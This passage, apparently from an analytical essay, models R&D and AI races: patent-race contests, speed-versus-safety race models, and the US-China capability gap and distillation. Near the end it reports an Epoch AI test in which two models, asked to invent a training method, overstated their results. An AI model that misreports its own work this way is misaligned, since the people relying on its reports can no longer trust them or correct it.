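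*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies how language models play a simplified AI race with the same structure. In each round, two companies each choose between a safe option, worth 1 unit of progress, and an unsafe one, worth 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company with more progress when it ends wins the prize. Suppose one company starts three units ahead and always plays safe, while its rival always plays unsafe. They are level after six rounds. The company with the head start wins only if the race ends after round five, which happens 20% of the time. They tie 16% of the time, and the rival wins the other 64%.

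Independent luck makes these outcomes less certain, because the contender who would finish later on average may still finish first. In the step-by-step race where A spends twice as much and B starts five steps ahead, A has a 9% chance of winning if the milestone takes six steps in all, 48% if it takes ten, and 87% if it takes twenty. Without a head start, B can win only through independent luck, and its chance in the ten-step race is 6.5%.

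How uncertainty about difficulty affects the chances of winning depends on what is unknown. If every step might take twice as long as expected for both laboratories, p stays the same, so the delay would change the date but not either laboratory's chance of winning. If the number of steps is unknown and one laboratory has a head start, who is likely to win depends on that number, as in the race of six, ten or twenty steps.

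News about one contender can change the forecast of both who will win and when. In the model in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991), firms do not know the true arrival rate. When a rival completes an intermediate stage, a firm's chance of winning falls because the gap has widened. But the rival's success also suggests that the project is easier than the firm had feared, so the firm expects to make the discovery sooner. A forecaster who hears that laboratory A has completed a step should usually raise A's chance of winning and move the expected discovery date earlier for both laboratories.

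Competitors may all be unsure whether the technology is possible at all. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) studies investors who share a belief about whether an innovation is feasible. If results arrive without delay, investment stays constant until that belief falls to a certain level, and then everyone stops for good. This kind of doubt makes it more likely that nobody wins.

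In many races, the firms' uncertainty is only partly shared. Vickers modeled these cases with a formula like Tullock's, in which each firm's research effort, measured by how fast it gains knowledge, is raised to a power ρ. The correlation between the firms' uncertainties is (ρ − 1)/ρ. When ρ is 1, the correlation is zero and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. As ρ increases, the correlation approaches 1 and the chance that the firm with the greatest effort wins approaches 100%. If A's effort is twice B's, A wins 66.7% of the time with no correlation, 80% when the correlation is 0.5 and 94% when it is 0.75.

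Correlation also delays the discovery, because the firms duplicate more of each other's work. With arrival rates of 0.24 a year for A and 0.12 for B, the average wait is 2.8 years if the uncertainties are independent, 3.7 years if the correlation is 0.5, and 4.2 years if it is perfect. In the last case, the wait is as long as if A were working alone.

Since ρ plays the same role as λ, a contender that spends twice as much as its rival could have an 80% chance of winning because of economies of scale, several steps or shared uncertainty. Records of winners and budgets alone are not enough to determine which. Finishing dates help, because with shared uncertainty the loser should usually finish close to a known distance behind the winner, while independent luck makes the gap vary more.

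### When the follower is growing faster

So far, budgets have stayed constant. Suppose now that neither laboratory has a head start and that A's spending, currently $200 million a year, triples every year, while B's $100 million quadruples. B draws level in annual spending when its faster growth has made up the initial ratio of two to one:

Years until level = ln(2) / ln(4/3) = 2.4

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table assumes smooth growth and counts totals from today, in millions of dollars.

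| Years from now | A's annual rate | B's annual rate | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 364 | 216 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,456 | 1,082 |
| 3 | 5,400 | 6,400 | 4,733 | 4,544 |
| 4 | 16,200 | 25,600 | 14,564 | 18,394 |

B's annual spending catches up with A's 2.4 years from now, but its total spending doesn't catch up until about 3.15 years from now, roughly nine months later. B spends at a lower rate than A until the 2.4-year mark, so the gap between their totals peaks then, at about $420 million, and closes only after B has outspent A by that amount.

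Which crossing matters depends on the type of race. In a memoryless race with λ = 1, only current spending counts. A would have a 67% chance of winning if the breakthrough came today, 60% if it came in a year, 53% in two years, 46% in three and 39% in four. B becomes a slight favourite after 2.4 years, but the odds don't change suddenly at that point.

In a cumulative race without luck, where progress is proportional to total spending, A wins if the milestone comes before the two laboratories' total spending draws level at 3.15 years, and B wins if it comes later. Each will have spent about $5.6 billion by then, so predicting the winner requires estimating whether the milestone will cost less than that. If there is a 60% chance that it will, A has a 60% chance of winning. Independent luck would bring the odds closer to even in either case, especially for a milestone reached near the 3.15-year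 mark.

Diminishing returns delay the crossing further. If progress per year is proportional to the square root of spending, B's accumulated progress catches up with A's after about 3.6 years, because A's early spending counts for more and B's large later budgets count for less. Past spending makes little difference at these growth rates. If A had already spent $400 million on the problem, two years' worth at its present rate, B's total would catch up less than three months later than if A had started from nothing.

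The growth rates matter much more. B's annual spending takes 2.4 years to match A's if it grows fourfold a year, but 4.5 years if it grows 3.5-fold and 1.4 years if it grows fivefold. Because a single crossing date would make the forecast look far more certain than it is, a forecaster who is unsure of the growth rates should calculate the crossing date for a range of them and compare the results with the range of plausible dates for the milestone.

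## What changes when rivals choose their spending in response to each other?

If laboratory A learns that laboratory B has doubled its budget, A may spend more to keep up, or it may decide the race is no longer worth the money. Calculations with fixed budgets ignore such reactions. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, accounts for these reactions by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no contender would gain by changing only its own.

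### How much to spend on a prize

Suppose that A and B each pay a single sum at the start and that the winner gets a prize worth V. With λ = 1, Tullock's formula gives A a chance of x/(x + y) if A spends x and B spends y. An extra dollar raises A's chance by y/(x + y)², so A should keep spending until that increase is worth exactly one dollar:

V × y / (x + y)² = 1

B's condition is the same with x and y exchanged, so the two spend equal amounts. The condition then becomes V/(4x) = 1, so each spends V/4 and has a 50% chance of winning. For a prize of $800 million, each spends $200 million and has an expected profit of $200 million.

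Both rivals would do better if they spent only $1 million each, because their chances would still be even. But either could then raise its chance of winning to 96% by spending $27 million, so the low budgets would not last.

As B's budget grows, A's best budget first rises and then falls. Solving the condition for x gives x = √(Vy) − y. With the $800 million prize, A should spend $150 million if B spends $50 million and $200 million if B spends $200 million. A's best budget falls to $150 million if B spends $450 million, and to nothing if B spends $800 million or more.

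Budgets also depend on the returns exponent, λ. In equilibrium, each of two contenders spends λV/4, so lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 halves each budget to $100 million. The formula fails when λ is above 2, because each side would then spend more than its half-share of the prize. Extra rivals reduce each budget but increase the total. With five equal contenders and λ = 1, each spends 16% of the prize, for a total of 80%.

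Budgets differ when the prize is worth more to one side. Say the new battery is worth $900 million to A, which already owns a factory, and $450 million to B. The two conditions then give budgets of $200 million for A and $100 million for B. A spends twice as much because it has twice as much to gain, and it wins two thirds of the time.

Contenders can also adjust their effort as the race goes on. In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) modelled identical firms that choose their research effort at every moment until a date when they would abandon the project. They work harder when the winner's prize is larger and as the final date approaches, and less when imitators earn more. If patents give perfect protection, each firm works harder when it has more rivals, but when imitation pays, more rivals can lead each firm to work less. Past work does not affect a firm's chance of success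 from then on, so its effort does not depend on who has done more work so far.

### When a small lead ends the race

In a cumulative race, the contender who is behind may drop out. Fudenberg and colleagues analysed two firms whose chance of discovery rises with experience, so research loses money at first and pays off later. A firm working alone would profit, but both would lose money if both continued until the discovery. One firm starts slightly earlier, and the other can never overtake it in experience.

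The follower drops out immediately, even if it is only one day behind. A firm with enough experience can profit from staying in, even against an active rival, and the leader reaches that point first. From then on the leader will certainly stay, so the follower would lose money by continuing and would have to quit. The follower can foresee this, so it has no reason to pay for the unprofitable period beforehand. If both firms had fixed budgets and could not quit, a one-day lead would barely move the odds from 50%.

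This result depends on the leader being able to stay ahead. In a two-stage race, a follower may stay in because it could finish the first stage before the leader does. Suppose two equal firms each spend $100 million a year, each stage takes a firm two years on average, and the prize is $480 million. If both always continued until one won, the race would last two and a half years on average. Each firm would spend $250 million on average, but its half chance of the prize would be worth only $240 million, so it would expect to lose $10 million.

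Once one firm has completed the first stage, its rival still has a 25% chance of winning, worth $120 million, but staying in would cost it $150 million on average, so it quits. Because both firms know that the loser of the first stage will quit, each can expect a profit of $40 million at the start, and both enter and compete hard for the first breakthrough. After that breakthrough, a forecaster who assumed fixed budgets would give the leader a 75% chance of winning, but the correct figure is 100%. If the prize were $700 million, the follower's chance would be worth $175 million, so it would stay and the 75% forecast would be right.

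Secrecy can also keep a follower in the race. If firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. In the 1983 analysis, as the delay shrinks to zero, even the smallest lead again decides the race.

### When the follower works harder

In Harris and Vickers's 1985 model, as Doraszelski recounts, progress is predictable, and a firm drops out if its rival has even the slightest advantage. In their 1987 model, each stage takes a random amount of time, so the follower stays in the race, but it spends less than the leader and tends to fall further behind. The firms compete hardest when they are level, because whichever pulls ahead is then very likely to win.

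Doraszelski doubted that real firms usually behave this way. In 2000, the start-up Transmeta unveiled a computer chip that used very little power, and Intel responded by promising to match it the following year. In Doraszelski's model, a firm with a large stock of knowledge can invest less because its past work may still bring success, and the follower eventually invests more than the leader.

The two models differ in how past work affects the value of new work. In the model with stages, completing a stage brings the leader closer to the prize, which makes its next dollar more valuable. In Doraszelski's model, past work partly replaces new work, which makes the next dollar less valuable. The follower can still work less than the leader early in the race if each addition to knowledge is worth more than the last. When a rival makes progress, a firm works harder if it already knows a lot and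 eases off if it knows little.

Tullock's contest can produce an extreme version of this replacement. Suppose that the prize is worth $800 million to each laboratory and that B has already done work equivalent to $100 million of new spending. In equilibrium, A spends $200 million, B spends $100 million, and each wins half the time, so B's head start saves it money but doesn't improve its odds. If the head start were worth $450 million, B could not cut its new spending enough to offset it. B would spend nothing more, A would spend $150 million, and B would win 75% of the time.

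### Choosing how risky to be

Contenders choose what kind of research to fund as well as how much to spend. Suppose A will certainly finish in three years and B's usual approach would certainly take four. B could instead try an unproven method with a 30% chance of working in two years and a 70% chance of taking six. The unproven method takes longer, an average of 4.8 years, but it raises B's chance of winning from zero to 30%. When second place is worth nothing, a contender that is behind has little to lose from a longer delay. A forecast based only on average completion dates would wrongly give B no chance of winning.

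Mark Whitmeyer examines this choice for identical contenders in *Distributional Competition*. Under a broad set of assumptions about cost, giving more of the total reward to the top finishers raises average performance and makes it riskier. In the patent-race version, breakthroughs come earlier than they would if a planner chose the same research programme for every firm to maximise their joint benefit. This is because each firm counts the whole prize as its gain, while the planner counts only the time saved, since a rival might have made the same discovery soon afterwards. Because the firms are identical, each has the same chance of winning however much risk they all take.

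### When speed also costs safety

Models of AI races add the possibility of a disaster that harms everyone, including the winner. Most recent ones build on *Racing to the Precipice*, the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which developers cut safety to finish first. In that model, according to Roussel and colleagues, the danger rises when developers know a lot about each other's progress. The models published in 2026 keep the conflict between speed and safety, but they differ in what the contenders choose and how those choices determine who is ahead.

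| Model | What each contender chooses | What determines who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide limited resources between speed and safety | More speed gives a better chance of being first |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop for good | Both advance at the same speed, so the last to stop is ahead |
| Roussel and colleagues | Whether to race or pause | A logistic formula: the capability gap divided by technological uncertainty, plus a boost for racing against a paused rival |
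| Gan | The share of computing capacity used for research | A logistic formula applied to arrival dates, which allocates a commercial prize |

Contenders may keep racing even when they expect the outcome to be bad. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once there are enough firms, they continue to pursue artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value. In an account from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for any race in which the danger is shared and the winner takes almost all of the prize.

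In Gan's baseline, which has three laboratories, each accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe, by at least 0.083. If all three agreed on a common pace, they would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize, since a month's head start takes customers from rivals but doesn't increase the total prize for the industry. The rest comes from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The laboratories finish in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 at a common pace.

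Danger slows the race when it is large enough compared with the reward for being ahead. In *Racing to Ruin*, when a firm that is level with its rival advances, its technology becomes more profitable and it takes a larger share of the market. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, both stop no later than when the rate of disaster equals the growth in profit from these two sources. With one set of values used in the paper, they stop after 1.0 units of progress if market shares don't depend on who is ahead. If shares respond moderately to a lead, they stop by 3.5 units at the latest. If news of a stop travels slowly, there can also be an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

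*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Suppose that profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research. Keeping pace lowers growth by 5 percentage points, so both firms benefit from it if racing carries a disaster rate above 5% a year. Even then, each could be tempted to race while the other holds back. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. When it is intermediate, both are equilibria, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium but all-out racing is not.

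Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern for two states. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster if the racing state wins. They measure the harm from a disaster as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Both states race when this multiple is below 1.6, assuming that they are level, the loser gets nothing, and technological uncertainty is 0.1. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then gives a state a smaller advantage.

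These choices can change each state's chance of winning. Suppose one state in this model leads by 0.2 on the capability scale, with uncertainty still at 0.1. It has an 88% chance of winning if both states race or both pause. If a disaster would be twice as bad as winning safely is good, the leader prefers to pause, since it will probably win anyway, while the follower prefers to race. The leader's chance of winning then falls to 62%.

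In Gan's model, a contender that holds back alone gives up nearly all its chance of winning the commercial prize. If one of three equal laboratories adopts the common pace by itself, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. Under Gan's formulas, the restrained laboratory's chance of winning then falls from one third to about 1%, while the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, the leader can pause without conceding the race. Under the strategy of restraint, a follower races until it catches up and then both move together, so the leader can lose a lead it could have kept.

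### Where the models agree

The most consistent finding is that contenders push harder when being first is worth more relative to being second. This holds for budgets in Tullock's contest, research effort in Reinganum's model, the limit on technology in *Racing to Ruin*, racing between states and research shares in Gan's model. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that a race whose outcome is more decisive is at least as dangerous under most assumptions. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that a larger reward for coming first will speed up a race, but can infer little from it about who will win, because every contender has the same reason to go faster.

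The models differ on how additional contenders affect risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed and raises the risk. In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn finds that additional players make everyone less reckless. In that paper's model, disaster strikes if activity passes an unknown threshold, and all players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently. Gan gets both results by changing one assumption. Each laboratory races harder if the total danger at a given pace stays the same as others join, but may slow down if every new laboratory brings its own danger.

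The effect of knowing more about a rival is just as unsettled. In the 1983 patent race, this knowledge helps the leader drive the follower out. In *Racing to Ruin*, it usually makes stopping easier, but faster detection can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. *Information Hazards in AI Races* concludes that knowing rivals' capabilities can either raise or lower the risk.

How rivals react when one firm slows down also depends on the model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down too if the firm credibly commits to slowing. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is large compared with what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, and by speeding up if it is small. With three laboratories, the threshold is a prize three times what each keeps. Gan's baseline assumes exactly this ratio, so rivals in it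 do not react to a small slowdown.

The direction of these models' results is more trustworthy than the exact figures. In Gan's model, halving the assumed sensitivity of the prize to arrival dates lengthens the race from 18 months to 29, and doubling it shortens the race to under 15. The 15% risk in the model of states comes from surveys of researchers' opinions.

### What a budget reveals

If contenders choose their budgets strategically, their spending already reflects what they believe about the prize and their chances. A forecaster who sees A spend $200 million and B spend $100 million might give A a two-thirds chance of winning, which would be correct if the prize were worth twice as much to A. But if B were spending less because it had already done $100 million worth of work, the odds would be even.

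Equal budgets can be just as misleading. Suppose the prize is worth $900 million to both laboratories and A gets twice as much research from each dollar. When the two spend the same amount, an extra dollar raises either laboratory's chance of winning equally. So in equilibrium they spend the same amount, $200 million each, but A wins two thirds of the time.

When firms adjust their budgets in response to progress, past spending can be a misleading guide to how much money matters. In the two-stage race with the $480 million prize, the firm that completes the first stage keeps spending while its rival quits. Its early success causes both the difference in spending and the win. The bigger spender in the final stage therefore always wins, and comparing the firms' spending in that stage alone could make money look more decisive than it is. If followers work harder than leaders, as they eventually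 do in Doraszelski's model, the same comparison would make money look less effective than it is.

A budget can still be useful evidence when the contender knows something that outsiders don't. If B suddenly doubles its spending, it may have had a promising result in private. A forecaster who already knows about that result should count only the effect of the additional research as new, because the result prompted the increase.

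The effect of money itself is easier to estimate from a change in spending that had nothing to do with who was ahead. Suppose the prize is worth $450 million to each of two equal laboratories, so each spends $112.5 million. The government then offers to pay half of A's costs because A is in a region with high unemployment. A's total spending rises to $200 million, B cuts its own to $100 million, and A's chance of winning rises from one half to two thirds. The extra money caused this increase, mostly by funding more research at A, since A would have had a 64% chance even if B had kept its budget at $112.5 million.

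## Do followers catch up, or do leaders pull further ahead?

When laboratory A publishes its battery results, laboratory B can skip every material that A has ruled out. B can also hire A's chemists or take apart its prototypes. Progress that a contender gains from a rival's work is called a spillover. Spillovers mostly help the follower, who has more to copy. But a lead can also be self-reinforcing, meaning that it helps the leader move faster. If A sells an early version of its battery, the revenue pays for more tests. An AI company can also use its best systems to help build the next ones.

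### An equation for the lead

Let G be A's lead over B in units of progress. A's own research adds a units a year and B's adds b. By learning from A, B also closes the gap at a rate s, the spillover rate. Then

Change in G per year = (a − b) − s × G

Suppose the laboratories start level, A's own research adds two units of progress a year (a = 2), B's adds one (b = 1), and B copies half of A's lead each year (s = 0.5). A pulls ahead at first because B has little to copy. Once A is two units ahead, B gains one unit a year from its own research and one from copying A, so it moves as fast as A. The lead then stays at two units, or one year's work for A, even if A keeps outspending B. Without spillovers, A would be ten units ahead after ten years.

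The lead settles at (a − b)/s, whatever the starting point. If A had begun ten units ahead, its lead would have shrunk to 2.7 units after five years. Copying alone cannot put B in front, because B has less to learn from A as it gets closer, but it keeps B close enough that it could still finish first by chance. If each laboratory's arrival date varies independently around its expected date with a standard deviation of one year, an expected lead of one year gives A a 76% chance of finishing first.

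Self-reinforcement adds a term that grows with the lead. If each unit of lead adds f units a year to A's progress, the equation becomes

Change in G per year = (a − b) + (f − s) × G

When f is smaller than s, the lead still settles, but at a higher level. When f is larger than s, the lead grows faster and faster. In the table, the other numbers are unchanged, and B's lag is the time since A was at B's present level.

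| f | Lead after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | B's lag after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 12 months |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 15 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 18 months |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 44.7 | 18 months |

After one year, the four leads are almost the same, so early data are little help in telling which kind of race this is. The lag in months is not much help later either. It is 18 months whether the lead is 10 units or 45, because a leader moving very fast was at B's level not long ago. In this equation, a follower that starts level and keeps learning from the leader at the same rate never falls more than 1/s years behind, which is two years here. The lag in months can therefore stay steady while the gap in capability widens rapidly.

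### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of this index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a second comparison. It overlaps with the first, since many of the best ones are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives these lags behind the best closed models:

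| Test | Date of the estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Furniture assembly, from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The lower rows cover narrower skills, so the table doesn't show that the general lag has grown to seven months. Estimates for a single skill also differ. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the UK government's AI Security Institute as finding in mid-2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

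How far followers seem to lag depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, took first place in a ranking of models' web-interface code. But it solved about 39% of a set of very hard mathematics problems on which some American models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Public tests may also make the lag look smaller than it is, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

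The size of a gap can look different in months than in points. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2026 open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or eight points. But it also estimated that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points take about seven months. A new frontier model widens the gap in points on the day it comes out, while the lag in months grows only as time passes.

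This helps explain why opinion swung sharply during 2026. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, against 60 for the leader, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflected the mood. As late as October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the smallest on record.

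*中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that by 8 December the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 18 points on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with four in January. Some of that change comes from a new version of the index, which gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex tasks for AI agents. The most recent widening, from 12 points to 18, is harder to dismiss. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

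### What followers gain from the leader

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up. Followers can often copy an advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

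But leaders copy too. They read the open literature, and they can pay more for researchers. Even a follower that understands a new method on the day it appears needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps advancing. Ho doubts that copied methods can make up for having a tenth of the compute. He thinks training on a leader's outputs helps more, perhaps enough for a follower to match the leader with several times less compute.

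A rough calculation supports a figure of that size. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute quadruples each year. If every developer's compute grew at that rate and capability depended only on compute, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 20 months behind. A seven-month lag would imply a compute gap of only 2.2 times, so something else must account for the remaining factor of four or five. That could be copying, but it could also be the follower's own good ideas or chips missing from the official count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute through 2025.

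The fact that the lag is short is much stronger evidence of copying than the fact that it is steady. Two developers that learned nothing from each other would also stay 20 months apart if their compute grew at the same rate.

If followers learn from the leader which ideas work, they should need fewer experiments and be able to put more of their research compute into final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tested this prediction on three companies.

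| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai looks much like OpenAI. Even MiniMax's result depends heavily on its video models. Without their training runs, its share falls to about 12%, although that figure is too low because the total still includes video research. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

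It may also be better to compare absolute spending than shares. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute outside its final training runs, while MiniMax spent about $110 million and Z.ai about $190 million. Both followers stayed within months of the frontier on a small fraction of OpenAI's spending, as we would expect if spillovers were strong. But they were also building smaller models and had less money for everything, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the saving came from copying.

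### The dispute over distillation

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs, called distillation, takes surprisingly little data. Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, were enough to transfer much of the skill of DeepSeek's R1 to smaller models, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Distillation works less well when the model being trained is smaller. On one mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model that uses about as many parameters per token scored 72.6%, and a very small one scored 28.9%.

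The American government regards distillation on this scale as an abuse. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web) reports that in September 2026 three security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by AsiaOne that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models.

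The two sides also disagree about how much it matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic agrees with Washington and wants tighter export controls. Anthropic knows how its own models are used, but it would also profit from weaker competitors.

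In the gap equation, blocking distillation lowers s. If s fell from 0.5 to 0.25, A's lead would settle at four units instead of two. Limiting a rival's chips lowers b, the rival's own research. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. If the gap widens after both kinds of restriction, a forecaster won't easily know which one caused it.

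A pause by the leader would better show how much the follower depends on copying. In the online essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States, and argue that the important figure is what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Suppose A stops with a two-unit lead while B is moving at two units a year. If all of B's speed comes from its own research, B catches up in a year and then moves ahead. If half comes from copying, as in the worked example, B takes 17 months to catch up. If all of it comes from copying, B keeps getting closer but never overtakes A.

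### What the leader gains from its lead

Sytsma's model of two economic blocs contains a similar equation for the gap in AI quality, in which λₓ (unrelated to the returns exponent λ) plays the same role as f − s. If nothing else affected the gap, it would halve in about five years at λₓ = −0.14 and grow at an increasing rate at any value above zero.

A lead can also reinforce itself when λₓ is negative. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI. If this loop is stronger than the forces that spread technology and its use to the follower, the gap widens even though the follower is still copying. In a slower loop, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, which allows more use and more learning.

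About 80% of Sytsma's simulations end in divergence, but that share depends on the range he chose for λₓ, so it is not the probability that divergence will happen. He drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five eighths of the draws were above zero, and all of those diverge. The upper limit rests on several assumptions, including that automated research makes software progress four times as fast and that the leader keeps a quarter of the resulting advantage while the rest leaks to rivals. If the leader kept a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2.

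Of the 2,024 simulations in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, 96% had a λₓ above zero. The cause of the gap also affects whether a follower can prevent it. Sytsma simulated a medium-strength campaign to restrict the leader's technology and hardware, starting once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The campaign prevented the 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases driven by use and investment, but in only 6% of those where the technology lead reinforced itself.

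Some evidence supports the income and hardware loop in AI. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and about 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States, against 10% to China, according to Epoch AI. These figures alone show only that a − b is large. Showing self-reinforcement would also require evidence that a wider lead brings in more revenue. There is one recent sign that it does. Chinese models used to compete on price, but Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scores 42 at $5.08.

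AI research done by AI could be a stronger feedback loop. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1% to 26%, and that the average OpenAI researcher's AI agents now do 5.7 working days' worth of work a day, up from half a day. These figures measure how much work the systems do, and progress may have sped up by much less.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested a harder skill by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which had already been exposed to the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. The result suggests that these models could not replace the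 people who invent new methods, but they could still speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments.

Followers can also use AI in their research, including publicly sold American models, so f should include only the benefit that the leader keeps to itself. That benefit comes from unreleased models and from having enough compute to run many more copies. Ho expects the advantage from running more copies to grow within a few years, and thinks it could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

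### How to tell which force is winning

The events of 2026 fit two readings. The first is that the 18-point gap is a temporary peak, reached because American companies released several models in quick succession. On this reading, the next Chinese releases will bring the lag back to its usual range, as Kimi K3 did in July. Export controls may lengthen the lag, but it will settle again. The second reading is that a lasting divergence began in the autumn, because the leaders' AI systems now do so much of the research that followers can't keep up by copying.

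We could tell them apart by observing whether the lead grows faster as it gets wider, while the ratio of the two sides' compute stays the same. In the battery example with f at zero, A's lead grows by 0.8 units in the first year but only 0.1 in the fifth, because B has more and more to copy. With f at 0.75, the lead grows by 1.1 units in the first year and 3.1 in the fifth.

To check this in AI, a forecaster would need to compare the two sides at the same stage of several release rounds, using one unchanged test, preferably with unpublished questions. The jump from 12 points to 18 covers only one round and was measured just after the Americans had released new models. If the frontier's pace rises well above 14 points a year and the followers speed up with it, spillovers are still working. If the followers instead keep their old pace with the same share of compute as before, the leaders are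 probably gaining from something they don't share.

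## Do better-funded firms win patent races?

Between 1975 and 1999, drug companies with more cash won more of the most heavily cited American patents, but the advantage was modest. In a race between two otherwise equal firms, having twice as much cash as its rival raised a firm's chance of winning from 50% to between 53% and 61%, depending on the years. Evidence of this kind is scarce because patent offices rarely record who lost a race.

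### Finding the losers

Data on winners alone can mislead, because the patent register does not record firms that abandoned their research, even if they did so only a month before a rival filed for the patent. If 80% of winners are well funded, money may have helped them. But if 80% of all contenders were well funded too, well-funded firms were no more likely to win than the others.

Economists have several ways to identify the firms in a patent race. A patent must cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so the owners of the cited patents are likely rivals. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first to invent rather than the first to file, and the patent office ruled on disputes between applicants who claimed the same invention. Its records name both sides. In some industries, such as disk drives, product specifications show how far each manufacturer has got.

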